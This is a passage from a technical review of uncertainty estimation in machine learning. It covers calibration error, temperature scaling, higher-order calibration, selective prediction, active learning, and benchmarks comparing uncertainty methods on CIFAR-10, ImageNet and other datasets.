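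An "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are more like porcupines.

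## Checking whether the numbers match observed error

Calibration depends on the size of the scores, not just their order. Ordinary labelled data are enough to check whether entropy is the right size, but checking mutual information requires several labels for the same input, which few datasets have.

### Expected calibration error

A classifier is fully calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the predicted distribution q, each class c occurs with frequency q(c). Since few images receive exactly the same ten probabilities, researchers usually test a weaker condition that involves only the top class. They sort the test predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the top class, and compare each bin's mean confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

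ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total.

Gillis and Trappenberg note that ECE is sensitive to bin size. Wide bins can hide calibration errors. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with 61% confidence, of which 79 are right, and 100 with 79% confidence, of which 61 are right. A single bin from 60% to 80% has a mean confidence of 70% and an accuracy of 70%, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 70% raises the ECE to 0.18.

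Narrow bins have the opposite fault, because each holds fewer predictions and chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 25 predictions with 80% confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 80% by about 6 percentage points on average. With 2,500 predictions, the average difference is about 0.6 points.

ECE checks only the probability of the top class, so it can miss errors in the other classes however the bins are chosen. Suppose a network assigns three classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 for a group of inputs, but their actual frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The top class is right 60% of the time, so the ECE is zero. Yet the prediction's entropy is 0.720 nats, while the mean log loss is 1.416 nats, largely because the network assigns 0.01 to a class that occurs 20% of the time.

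A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% is calibrated but uninformative. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore list log loss and the Brier score alongside ECE, because both reward sharp predictions as well as calibrated ones. The log loss of that network is 2.303 nats, the same as for random guessing.

### Entropy as expected log loss

Predictive entropy is the expected log loss of a fully calibrated model, not a probability of error. If a model is fully calibrated, each class c occurs with frequency q(c) among the inputs that receive the prediction q. The mean log loss on those inputs is then −Σ q(c) log q(c), which is the entropy of q. To check whether a model's entropy matches its observed log loss, we can group test inputs by entropy and compare the two means in each group.

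A model can pass this check without being fully calibrated. If it predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three classes whose true frequencies are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, the entropy and the mean log loss are both 0.950 nats, because the loss is the same whichever of the last two classes occurs.

Suppose a two-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time. Its predicted entropy is 0.325 nats. Each right answer has a log loss of −log 0.9 = 0.105 and each wrong one has a log loss of −log 0.1 = 2.303, so the mean log loss is 0.7 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.303 = 0.765. The entropy therefore underestimates the mean loss by more than half.

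In 2019, Laves and colleagues proposed an "uncertainty calibration error" that compares entropy with the error rate directly. It divides entropy by its maximum, log K for K classes, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and then measures the gap between this normalised entropy and the error rate in each bin.

Normalised entropy should not equal the error rate, even for a calibrated model. With two classes, a prediction of 0.9 has a normalised entropy of 0.469. If the model is calibrated, its error rate is 0.1 and the gap is 0.369. If it is right only 70% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.169, so the overconfident model scores better. Comparing entropy with log loss avoids this problem.

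### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling, which Gillis and Trappenberg trace to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, is the standard baseline for correcting overconfidence. It divides the model's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature T, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data. A temperature above 1 makes the predictions less confident.

In the two-class example, the raw outputs differ by log(0.9/0.1) = 2.197. A probability of 0.7 requires a difference of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847, so the right temperature is 2.197/0.847 = 2.59. At that temperature, the predicted entropy and the mean log loss are both 0.611 nats.

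The two numbers meet because of how the temperature is fitted. If the raw outputs are v_k, the scaled probabilities are p_k and the correct class is y, then

log loss = log Σ exp(v_k/T) − v_y/T,

entropy = log Σ exp(v_k/T) − Σ p_k v_k/T.

The derivative is zero at the temperature that minimises the mean log loss, so v_y and Σ p_k v_k have the same mean over the held-out data. The mean log loss therefore equals the mean entropy.

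This equality holds only for the held-out set as a whole. Suppose the same model gives another group of inputs a confidence of 0.6 and is right on 80% of them. No single temperature can correct both groups, because this one needs a temperature of 0.29 and the overconfident one needs 2.59.

### Calibration can change the order

With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how one network's predictions rank by entropy, because it moves them all towards or away from even odds without changing which are closer. With three or more classes, the ranking can change. The table shows two predictions before and after scaling with a temperature of 2.

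| Probabilities before | Entropy before | Probabilities after | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.510, 0.490, 0.0002 | 0.695 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.742 |
| 0.818, 0.091, 0.091 | 0.600 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.950 |

The first prediction has the higher entropy before scaling, but the second has the higher entropy afterwards because its probability spreads over all three classes. An active learner that ranked by entropy would therefore choose a different example after calibration, even though scaling doesn't change the network's weights or predicted classes.

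Scaling each ensemble member separately can change how mutual information ranks inputs, even with two classes. In the worked example, input C (0.95 and 0.65) has a mutual information of 0.077 nats and input D (0.6 and 0.4) has 0.020. If we multiply every member's raw outputs by four, the mutual information falls to 0.028 for C and rises to 0.245 for D. This happens because C's members now both assign probabilities close to 1 to the same class, while D's members assign high probabilities to opposite classes.

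Scaling only the averaged prediction avoids this, but predictive entropy then comes from scaled probabilities and average entropy from unscaled ones, so their difference is no longer a mutual information.

### Why mutual information needs repeated labels

Mutual information is the ensemble's estimate of its regret under log loss. To check the estimate, we need the actual regret, but the log loss on a label also includes noise, and we can't separate regret from noise with only one label per input.

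Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) use X-rays to explain the difficulty in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. A model gives each scan in a group a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, in which case the prediction is as good as possible. Or half the scans may clearly show that a cast is needed and the other half that it isn't, but the model can't tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are positive in both cases, so the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

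A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan shows whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. The two doctors will disagree on about half of the scans if every scan is ambiguous, and on none if every scan is clear.

The same test works for an ensemble. Suppose the ensemble's predictions for many inputs are 0.95 and 0.10, as they are for input B in the worked example. If half of those inputs have a 95% chance of belonging to class 1 and the other half have a 10% chance, two independent annotators will agree on 86% of them. If every input instead has a 52.5% chance, the annotators will agree on only 50%. The averaged prediction is right in both cases, but the ensemble's mutual information is right only in the first.

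Ahdritz and colleagues call this stronger condition higher-order calibration. A model meets it if, within each group of inputs for which it predicts the same weighted set of label distributions, the true label distributions match that set in the same proportions. Any weighted average over the predicted set then equals the corresponding average over the true distributions in the group. So the average entropy of the predicted distributions equals the average entropy of the true ones, and the mutual information equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean.

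The guarantee applies to groups of inputs, not to single inputs. On this account, epistemic uncertainty arises because the model treats different inputs as the same. A model that learned to separate the clear fractures from the clear sprains would have no epistemic uncertainty about those scans.

A model can estimate the label noise correctly and still fail the condition. If the true labels contain no noise, a model that is always certain of the wrong class has an average entropy of zero, which matches the noise exactly even though all its predictions are wrong.

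### How many labels are enough

Two labels per input are enough to check the Brier version of epistemic uncertainty. With two classes, the share of inputs on which both labels are class 1 estimates the mean of the squared true probability. Subtracting the square of the mean true probability gives the variance of the true probability, which is the only quantity the Brier version depends on.

Two labels per input are not enough to determine entropy, because entropy is not a quadratic function. Ahdritz and colleagues approximate it with polynomials, and each additional label per input lets them measure one more power of the true probability. For two classes, their guarantee requires about 2.6 times as many labels per input to halve the permitted error in average entropy.

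They tested the idea on CIFAR-10H, which has at least 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They trained an ordinary network on single labels, then used half of CIFAR-10H to correct its predictions and the other half to test them. The noise estimates became more accurate with more labels per image, and using more than two gave a clear benefit.

Inspecting the images also supported the split. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty showed objects from odd angles or in close crops, which people recognised easily. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were generally low quality or ambiguous, and the annotators disagreed about them. The annotators also disagreed about a few images that did not look ambiguous at all, including one of a cat held by a person, so annotator disagreement is an imperfect proxy for noise.

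In many applications, nobody can collect repeated labels. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that a patient's health outcome happens only once. A hospital can ask several doctors to read the same scan, but it cannot observe several independent recoveries from the same operation.

### Ensembles that disagree too little

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a network to predict two people's labels for the same image, with the first label available when it predicts the second. Because the two people answer independently, the first label can improve the second prediction only if the network's probabilities for that image differ from the true ones.

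For a label y, their estimate of epistemic variance is

p(y) × [p(y again, given y) − p(y)].

Suppose a network predicts a 50% chance that a coin will land heads. If the 50% reflects a fair coin, seeing one head leaves the predicted chance of another at 50%, and the epistemic variance is zero. If it reflects uncertainty about whether the coin has two heads or two tails, seeing one head raises the predicted chance of another to 100%, and the epistemic variance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network whose predictions of pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense also has the correct epistemic variance.

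If the epistemic variance is calibrated, we can use Chebyshev's inequality to put limits on the true probability. For example, when a network predicts 50% with an epistemic variance of 0.002, the true probability lies between 30% and 70% for at least 95% of such inputs.

They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10H. They trained every network first on another set of human labels for CIFAR-10's training images, then on half of CIFAR-10H. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image. The table compares each method's predicted variance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over the classes. The last two methods predict pairs, and the second of them uses a network design that accounts for distances between inputs.

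| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder task | Actual, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Pair prediction | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair prediction, distance-aware | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error was nearly three times as high on the harder task as on the original one, but its disagreement was the same. Disagreement therefore accounted for about a quarter of the error on the original task and less than a tenth on the harder one. The ensemble's ordinary calibration error was also the same on both tasks, at 0.03, so one could not tell from either number that the ensemble fitted the harder task badly.

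Johnson and colleagues explain that when a model cannot represent the true pattern, or training fails to find it, more data can lead every ensemble member to the same wrong answer. The members' disagreement then falls towards zero while the error remains. The experiment measured variance instead of mutual information, but mutual information is also low when members barely differ.

This helps explain why mutual information can be a usable ranking score but a poor estimate of regret. An ensemble whose members disagree a quarter as much as they should on every input will still rank the inputs correctly. But the shortfall is a different fraction on the harder task, so a correction fitted on one task would fail on the other.

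Later work has concentrated on measuring this kind of error. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies how well it can be estimated from pairs of labels for two-class models that report a mean and a variance. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes an Expected Epistemic Calibration Error, which tests whether reported epistemic uncertainty matches the spread of predictions around the truth. Hoarau proves that this condition is strictly stronger than ordinary calibration and finds substantial differences between methods with similar predictive performance.

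### When to abstain

Selective prediction, where a model abstains on its most uncertain inputs, depends only on the order of the scores. But the ideal order ranks inputs by expected loss, which links the task to calibration.

Hofman and colleagues prove this for the area under the loss–rejection curve. Suppose a model answers the k inputs with the lowest scores and abstains on the rest. We take its mean loss on the answered inputs, then average over every k from 1 to n. If c_j is the expected loss on the input in position j, the result is

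(1/n) Σ w_j c_j, where w_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n.

The weights fall as j rises, because the model answers the first inputs at every k but the last ones only when it answers nearly every input. The sum is therefore smallest when the inputs are in order of increasing expected loss. For three inputs with expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the area is 0.18 in that order and 0.43 in the reverse order.

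Total uncertainty is the ensemble's estimate of the true expected loss, which is unknown. It should be computed with the loss that matters in the application. Log loss gives predictive entropy, and the error rate gives one minus the top probability of the averaged prediction.

Entropy and the probability of error can rank predictions differently when there are more than two classes. In the temperature example, the scaled prediction of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has higher entropy than the one of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. But if the probabilities are right, the first prediction is wrong 40% of the time and the second 50%. Someone who wants few mistakes should abstain on the second before the first, while someone who wants low log loss should do the opposite.

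Hofman and colleagues checked the result with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that classified forest cover types. For each of log, Brier and zero-one loss, the total uncertainty measure based on that loss ranked the predictions best. The choice of measure mattered most for zero-one loss.

Mutual information is in principle the wrong score for deciding which predictions to reject, because it leaves out noise, which also causes mistakes. Hofman and colleagues therefore question the common practice of judging epistemic scores by how well they work for rejection. They also warn that the proof that counting noise helps assumes scores that follow the actual expected loss, so a poor ensemble will weaken the advantage.

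The expected loss also depends on which model's prediction the user receives. Schweighofer and colleagues compared scores when the predictions came from one network and when they came from the average of ten. They varied the share of inputs the model answered from half to all, and measured the area under the accuracy curve. The table gives the area in per cent, averaged over four image datasets.

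| Score | One network predicts | The average predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The one network's own entropy | 87.50 | 89.20 |
| Cross-entropy of the one network with all ten | 88.24 | 89.46 |
| Cross-entropy of the average with all ten | 88.22 | 90.30 |
| Predictive entropy | 88.12 | 90.23 |
| Average entropy | 87.95 | 90.11 |
| Mutual information | 88.12 | 90.07 |

They conclude that the score should match the model that makes the prediction. The evidence is strong when the ensemble's average makes the prediction, because the matching cross-entropy then leads the one based on a single network by 0.84 points. When a single network makes the prediction, the matching score leads by 0.02 points, well within the variation between runs. Using the ensemble to score a single network's predictions does help, though, since every ensemble score in the table beats that network's own entropy.

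Mutual information also does better than the theory might suggest. It ties with predictive entropy when a single network makes the prediction and trails by only 0.16 points when the networks' predictions are averaged. These datasets contain little noise, so most mistakes probably come from what the networks failed to learn. Mutual information should fall further behind on ambiguous images, where noise causes more of the mistakes.

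### Does better calibration improve the choice of labels?

Calibration can help an active learner only if it improves the order of the scores.

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on materials in *When Active Learning Fails*. They trained models on compounds without fluorine to predict properties such as formation energy, which indicates how stable a compound is. Active learning then added fluorine compounds to the training set, starting with those on which the models disagreed most. A second experiment left out iron instead. The error of a single trained network rose from 0.036 eV per atom on familiar compounds to 1.091 on fluorine compounds, but only from 0.037 to 0.064 on iron compounds.

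The researchers calibrated the uncertainties on familiar compounds held out from training, using either linear rescaling or a small neural network. As expected, the linearly rescaled scores gave almost the same learning curves as the original ones. The neural network could change the order of the scores, but it did not reliably improve the results either.

Random choice was hard to beat with or without calibration. For formation energy with fluorine left out, random choice matched or beat choosing by uncertainty until the learner had added about 20% of the available fluorine compounds. With iron left out, the ensemble's uncertainty was slightly ahead of random choice, but the difference was within the variation between runs. Dale and colleagues conclude that calibration cannot fix a poor uncertainty estimate. If the models' disagreement does not indicate which compounds they need to be trained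 on, rescaling it will not add that information.

Greenman and colleagues found something similar in a benchmark for protein engineering, where models use a protein's sequence to predict how well it works. Choosing sequences by uncertainty often beat random choice, especially in later rounds, but better-calibrated uncertainty did not necessarily lead to better choices.

Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, report a more favourable result from using calibration error to choose which images to label, rather than correcting the scores. Their learner estimates the model's calibration error on each unlabelled image from labelled images that received similar predictions, then requests labels for the images with the highest estimated error. It breaks ties by choosing the image with the lowest confidence.

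The table gives the results at the end of labelling, averaged over ten runs. BADGE is an established rule that also favours variety within each batch.

| Rule | Fashion-MNIST, ECE | Fashion-MNIST, accuracy | CIFAR-10, ECE | CIFAR-10, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.200 | 77.9% | 0.287 | 63.8% |
| Margin | 0.190 | 79.5% | 0.276 | 66.0% |
| BALD | 0.175 | 80.8% | 0.272 | 65.9% |
| BADGE | 0.186 | 80.3% | 0.270 | 67.0% |
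| Calibration error first | 0.165 | 81.9% | 0.261 | 67.0% |

The new rule had the lowest ECE on both datasets. It also had the highest accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and tied with BADGE on CIFAR-10. Bui and colleagues take this as evidence that a well-calibrated model finds more informative examples.

However, the lower ECE may only reflect the higher accuracy. If a network is overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For the five rules in the table, that sum is between 0.97 and 0.99 on Fashion-MNIST and between 0.92 and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. On each dataset, the networks seem to have been about equally confident whichever rule chose their training data, so those that made fewer mistakes had a lower ECE.

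They also multiplied each image's raw outputs by a random factor and found that least-confidence sampling became less accurate. This experiment has a similar weakness, because using a different factor for each image scrambles the ranking as well as the calibration. Using the same factor for every image would have tested calibration alone better.

They also tried temperature scaling after every round. This required setting aside 20% of the labelled images to fit the temperature, which left fewer for training. Accuracy fell significantly, and the calibration error was higher than with their own rule. When labels are scarce, they may be more useful for training than for calibration.

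Their rule appears to choose useful examples, which makes estimated calibration error a promising acquisition score. This result does not show whether calibrating entropy or mutual information would improve the examples selected with those scores.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Calibration on familiar data is a weak guide to calibration on other data. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still write that temperature scaling and similar corrections improve calibration only on familiar data and degrade when the data distribution shifts. They rate deep ensembles highest for calibration, citing a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles degraded most gradually as image corruption became more severe.

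In the two-class example, a temperature of 2.59 correctly turned a confidence of 0.9 into 0.7. If the camera lens then gets dirty and accuracy falls to 55% while the raw outputs stay the same, the scaled model's entropy is still 0.611 nats, but its mean log loss rises to 0.738. The right temperature would now be about 11, which no one could have worked out from the old data. The old correction is still better than none, since the unscaled model's log loss would be 1.094.

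Dale and colleagues found that a correction fitted on familiar data sometimes reduced the calibration error on familiar compounds but increased it on unfamiliar ones, and sometimes did the reverse. When they left fluorine out for formation energy, a neural network correction brought the error on familiar compounds close to zero, but a cruder linear correction worked slightly better on the fluorine compounds.

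Active learning itself causes a distribution shift because, as Bui and colleagues point out, the labelled set stops resembling the pool as soon as the learner starts choosing what to label. If the learner mostly selects difficult images, a temperature fitted on part of the labelled set will suit those images and may leave the model underconfident on ordinary ones.

Labels from the new conditions can partly fix this. With 400 labelled images from the dirty camera, we could estimate the new accuracy to within about 5 percentage points and fit a new temperature. But no temperature would calibrate a digit classifier for pictures of boots, because its accuracy there is zero and its confidence, with ten classes, is always at least 10%.

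## Whether a winner on one task wins on the others

A method that does well at out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is only slightly more likely than its rivals to do well at active learning, and other methods rank highest on calibration. The rankings would still differ somewhat even if every score were perfect, because the tasks require different scores.

### Five ideal scores on one curve

Paplhám and colleagues compared the other tasks on the same regression problem they had used to compare two kinds of active learning. It has a single input x between 0.01 and 1, and the true curve, the noise and the density of the training inputs are known. At low x, the curve oscillates fast and there is little noise. The standard deviation of the noise rises from about 0.04 at x = 0.1 to 2 at x = 1. Around x = 0.4, they cut the density of training inputs to 2% of normal. They fitted a Bayesian regression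 model to 50 training points, then computed the ideal score for each of five objectives under squared loss.

| Objective | Ideal score for an input |
|---|---|
| Selective prediction | Noise variance plus the squared gap between prediction and true curve |
| Finding regret | The squared gap alone |
| OOD detection | Density of new inputs divided by density of training inputs |
| Active learning, to learn the parameters | ½ log(1 + model's variance / noise variance) |
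| Active learning, to improve accuracy | Expected fall in average error after retraining with the label |

Each objective selected the 20% of inputs with the highest scores. Two random selections of that size would share about 20% of their inputs. Selective prediction and regret shared 41%, but selective prediction shared at most 2% with OOD detection or either kind of active learning. No other pair shared much more than half of its inputs.

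Selective prediction picks the noisy inputs on the right, where even a perfect model would make large errors. Those inputs are poor choices for labelling because each label is so unreliable. They are not out-of-distribution either, since the training data are densest there.

Paplhám and colleagues designed the problem to make the objectives conflict, with one region for each kind of difficulty. Their example proves that the objectives can conflict when nothing has to be estimated, but finding out how often they conflict in practice requires comparing real methods on real data.

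### How to test for consistency

To test whether a winner on one task wins on the others, we train a set of methods once and score the same networks on every task, so that differences between tasks can't come from differences in training. We correct each metric for the classifier's accuracy, rank the methods on each task, and compute the rank correlation between every pair of tasks. Finally, we retrain everything from new random seeds and correlate each task's new ranking with its original one. If the correlation is 0.9 between seeds but 0.3 between tasks, the rankings differ between tasks by far more than chance variation in training can explain.

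The correction for accuracy matters most for selective prediction, where Paplhám and colleagues use a normalised area,

(area − ideal area) / (random area − ideal area),

where the area is the one under the loss–rejection curve. The result is 0 for the best possible order of the model's own predictions and 1 for a random order. For the earlier example of three inputs with expected losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the ideal area is 0.183 and the random area is 0.3. A score that swaps the first two inputs has an area of 0.217, which becomes 0.29 after normalising. A score that reverses the order gets 2.14, so values above 1 are possible.

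They applied the same correction to regret, which they could measure because CIFAR-10H has repeated human labels. Active learning is an exception to the first two steps. The learner has to retrain its networks on the labels it chooses, and the metric is accuracy, so a method gets credit for being a good classifier.

### Fourteen methods on CIFAR-10

Paplhám and colleagues ran this test on fourteen methods with three seeds, using each method's epistemic score. The table ranks seven of them, with log loss for the last three columns. BatchEnsemble imitates an ensemble within one network by having members share most of their weights. SWAG fits a Gaussian distribution to snapshots of the weights taken during training. The variational network learns a mean and a spread for every weight.

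| Method | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 2 | 1 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Laplace | 4 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SWAG | 11 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Variational network | 9 | 13 | 14 | 3 | 4 |

The next table gives the rank correlations over all fourteen methods. The diagonal shows how well two seeds agree on the same task.

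| | Near OOD | Far OOD | Active learning | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near OOD | 0.91 | | | | |
| Far OOD | 0.92 | 0.91 | | | |
| Active learning | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.89 | | |
| Selective prediction | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.93 | |
| Regret | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The rankings of methods on near and far OOD detection agree as closely as rankings from two seeds of the same task. The rankings on OOD detection and active learning agree much less, at about 0.35, and neither agrees much with the ranking on finding regret.

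However, with only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.34 is compatible with true values from about −0.25 to 0.75, if we treat the methods as a random sample of possible methods. Agreement between seeds doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because every seed uses the same fourteen methods. Removing DDU alone would change the correlation between near OOD detection and active learning to 0.57.

DDU was the best method for far OOD detection but second to last at active learning. Its score is based on feature density, which suits OOD detection, but using that score for acquisition hurts accuracy because it selects the most unusual images in the pool for labeling. Average accuracy over the rounds was 0.673 with DDU, compared with 0.776 for an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen images.

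The ranking depends heavily on the correction for accuracy. The evidential network came first at finding regret after this normalisation, but its raw regret area was 0.81, the worst of the fourteen methods, against 0.14 for the deep ensemble. Underconfidence may explain both results. If a network gives the right class a probability of only 55% when it should be nearly 100%, both its regret and its entropy are high. An underconfident network's entropy can therefore rank its regret well because the underconfidence itself causes the regret. The normalised area measures how good the score is, but someone deploying one of these methods would care more about the raw area, on which the deep ensemble came third.

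Even on the same task, the ranking of methods depends on the loss. When Paplhám and colleagues switched from log loss to the Brier loss, the evidential network fell from first to thirteenth of fourteen methods at finding regret. The methods' regret rankings under different losses correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

### Other datasets

Agreement between OOD detection and active learning was no better on the DCIC collection, where the median correlation was −0.21. The median covers five datasets, with correlations of −0.30, −0.26, −0.21, 0.39 and 0.64. Paplhám and colleagues left out three others because the methods' rankings at finding regret differed too much between two seeds. Because the correlations vary so widely, the median is weak evidence that methods good at one task are bad at the other, but it gives no support to the idea that the same methods do well on both.

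On APPA-REAL (the face photographs with guesses of age), the rankings for OOD detection and active learning correlated at 0.21 for near OOD inputs and 0.31 for far ones. The OOD detection rankings correlated more strongly with the regret ranking than on CIFAR-10H, at 0.64 for near inputs and 0.47 for far ones. The near and far rankings again correlated well with each other, at 0.74.

Active learning may differ from the other tasks because it rewards choosing good training data, and good uncertainty estimates are only one way to do that. Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing CIFAR-10 images for the same type of network. Under the Brier loss, the rules that gave higher accuracy also gave models with lower average regret, with a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy correlated much less with how well a model's epistemic score ranked its own regret, at 0.47 under the Brier loss and 0.17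 under log loss. Active learning can therefore produce a better classifier without improving its uncertainty scores. This is consistent with the earlier finding that even using the true regret to choose what to label often worked less well than using ordinary scores.

### When a model has to limit both risk and regret

On CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked almost identically on selective prediction and on finding regret, with a correlation of 0.96. For models trained on the full spread of annotators' labels, the correlation was 0.92 on APPA-REAL and a median of 0.81 on DCIC. This is the best evidence for consistency between tasks, and Paplhám and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain it.

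Suppose a model has to answer as many inputs as possible, while its average expected loss on those inputs stays at or below r and its average regret stays at or below γ. For each input, let A be the noise, meaning the loss of the best possible predictor, and let E be the regret, so the expected loss is A + E. Answering the input uses up A + E − r of the first limit and E − γ of the second. If a and b are the prices of breaching the two limits (Lagrange multipliers, in the language of optimisation), the model should answer when

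a(A + E − r) + b(E − γ) < 1.

We can collect the terms in A and E and divide by 2a + b. The rule becomes

(1 − λ)A + λE < τ, with λ = (a + b)/(2a + b),

where τ is a threshold that is the same for every input. The best score for abstaining is therefore a weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. If only the limit on loss matters, b is zero and λ is ½, which ranks inputs by total expected loss. If only the limit on regret matters, a is zero and λ is 1, which ranks them by regret alone. Noise never gets more weight than regret, because regret counts against both limits and noise against only one.

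The choice of λ can change which of two animal pictures the model should abstain on first. One picture is so blurred that people split evenly between cat and dog, and the model also gives each 50%, so A is 0.693 nats and E is zero. The other is plainly a cat, but the model gives cat only 55%, so A is zero and E is 0.598. With λ = ½, the scores are 0.347 and 0.299, and the model should abstain on the blurred picture first. With λ = 0.6, they are 0.277 and 0.359, and the clear picture comes first. The order changes at a λ of about 0.54, so a modest concern with regret can reverse the decision.

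Real test sets seldom contain such pairs. For networks trained on single labels, the true expected loss and the true regret ranked the CIFAR-10H images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. When the two give the same order, every weighted sum of them does too, so a method that does well for one value of λ will do well for all.

The rankings of methods for selective prediction and for regret can stop agreeing when networks learn the label noise properly. Training on the full spread of annotators' labels reduced regret's median share of the expected loss from 59% to 37% on DCIC. On Treeversity#6, a set of tree photographs, the two rankings then correlated at only 0.25, although two seeds of the regret ranking still agreed at 0.82. Selective prediction is therefore a good stand-in for finding regret on many current datasets, but this depends on how those datasets and networks behave.

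### Entropy and mutual information on the same networks

Comparing measures with the method fixed gives a more consistent winner than comparing methods. That winner is not mutual information, although theory suggests it should be the best score for finding regret, because it is the expected regret of a Bayesian model. The table gives Paplhám and colleagues' results for the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10H as normalised areas, where lower is better.

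| Score | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.495 | 0.478 |
| Average entropy | 0.462 | 0.450 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.461 | 0.450 |

For the deep ensemble, predictive entropy detected regret better than mutual information did, and so did average entropy, which is supposed to measure only noise. Across the fourteen methods, total uncertainty detected regret better than the epistemic score for twelve and tied for the other two.

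One likely reason is that noise and regret tend to occur on the same images, so average entropy can locate regret indirectly. For these networks, the true noise and the true regret had a rank correlation of 0.87, because a network trained on single labels is often confidently wrong about images that people find ambiguous. Mutual information can locate regret only through disagreement between ensemble members, and members that share a training set can make the same mistake, as Johnson and colleagues found.

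Predictive entropy also did better than mutual information on most pairs of datasets in OOD detection, and usually at least as well in active learning. Entropy is therefore a safer default across tasks than any one method. This evidence comes largely from image datasets with little noise, and entropy could do worse than mutual information where noise and ignorance occur on different inputs.

### Nineteen methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

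In an earlier benchmark that included calibration, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) evaluated nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using CIFAR-10 and, for all but one method, ImageNet. They trained each method with five seeds. When a method produced several predictions per image, they tried up to fourteen measures for reducing them to one number and reported the best for each task. Their winners are therefore combinations of a method and a measure, and the same method could be scored with different measures on different tasks.

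On ImageNet, different methods did best on each of three tasks. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance between features, was best at telling ordinary photographs from mildly corrupted ones. Two evidential methods were best at giving wrong predictions higher uncertainty than correct ones. A Laplace approximation and temperature scaling were no better at this than an ordinary network, but they had much lower calibration error.

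Two of these wins came partly from how the methods were prepared. Mucsányi and colleagues had fitted the Mahalanobis detector on corruptions of the same kind and severity as those in the test, and its advantage disappeared when they made the corruption one level more severe. The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling both used held-out data to adjust their confidence. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that tailoring a score to its task matters more than the general intuition behind the score. DDU's result supports this, because DDU relies on a similar idea to the Mahalanobis detector but was the worst of all the methods at detecting the corrupted photographs, with an AUROC of 0.675.

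Benchmarks also appear to contradict each other on evidential methods because their metrics treat accuracy differently. On ImageNet, *probly* found that these methods did consistently worse than an ordinary network at selective prediction, whereas the evidential network came first in Paplhám and colleagues' test. *probly* measures accuracy on the answered inputs, which penalises weaker classifiers, while Paplhám and colleagues correct for accuracy. Using the same networks for both measurements, Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential methods were best at giving mistakes higher uncertainty than correct predictions, but did worse on a metric that included accuracy. When they required similar accuracy from every method, the evidential methods also lost their advantage in ranking mistakes.

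A ranking for one task may not even carry over to another dataset. For nine of the thirteen tasks, the rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because many methods performed so similarly that tiny differences can reorder them. For example, most were within 0.014 of the ordinary network's AUROC at predicting mistakes on ImageNet.

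The results also showed larger differences between datasets. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs more severely, accuracy fell below 25%, but the scores still separated right predictions from wrong ones almost as well as before. On CIFAR-10, the scores got worse along with the accuracy, so testing only on that dataset would have led to the wrong conclusion about ImageNet.

### What correlated estimates mean

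Mucsányi and colleagues' best-known finding is that images that scored high on one part of the identity, average entropy, nearly always scored high on the other, mutual information. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve ImageNet methods that provide both. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

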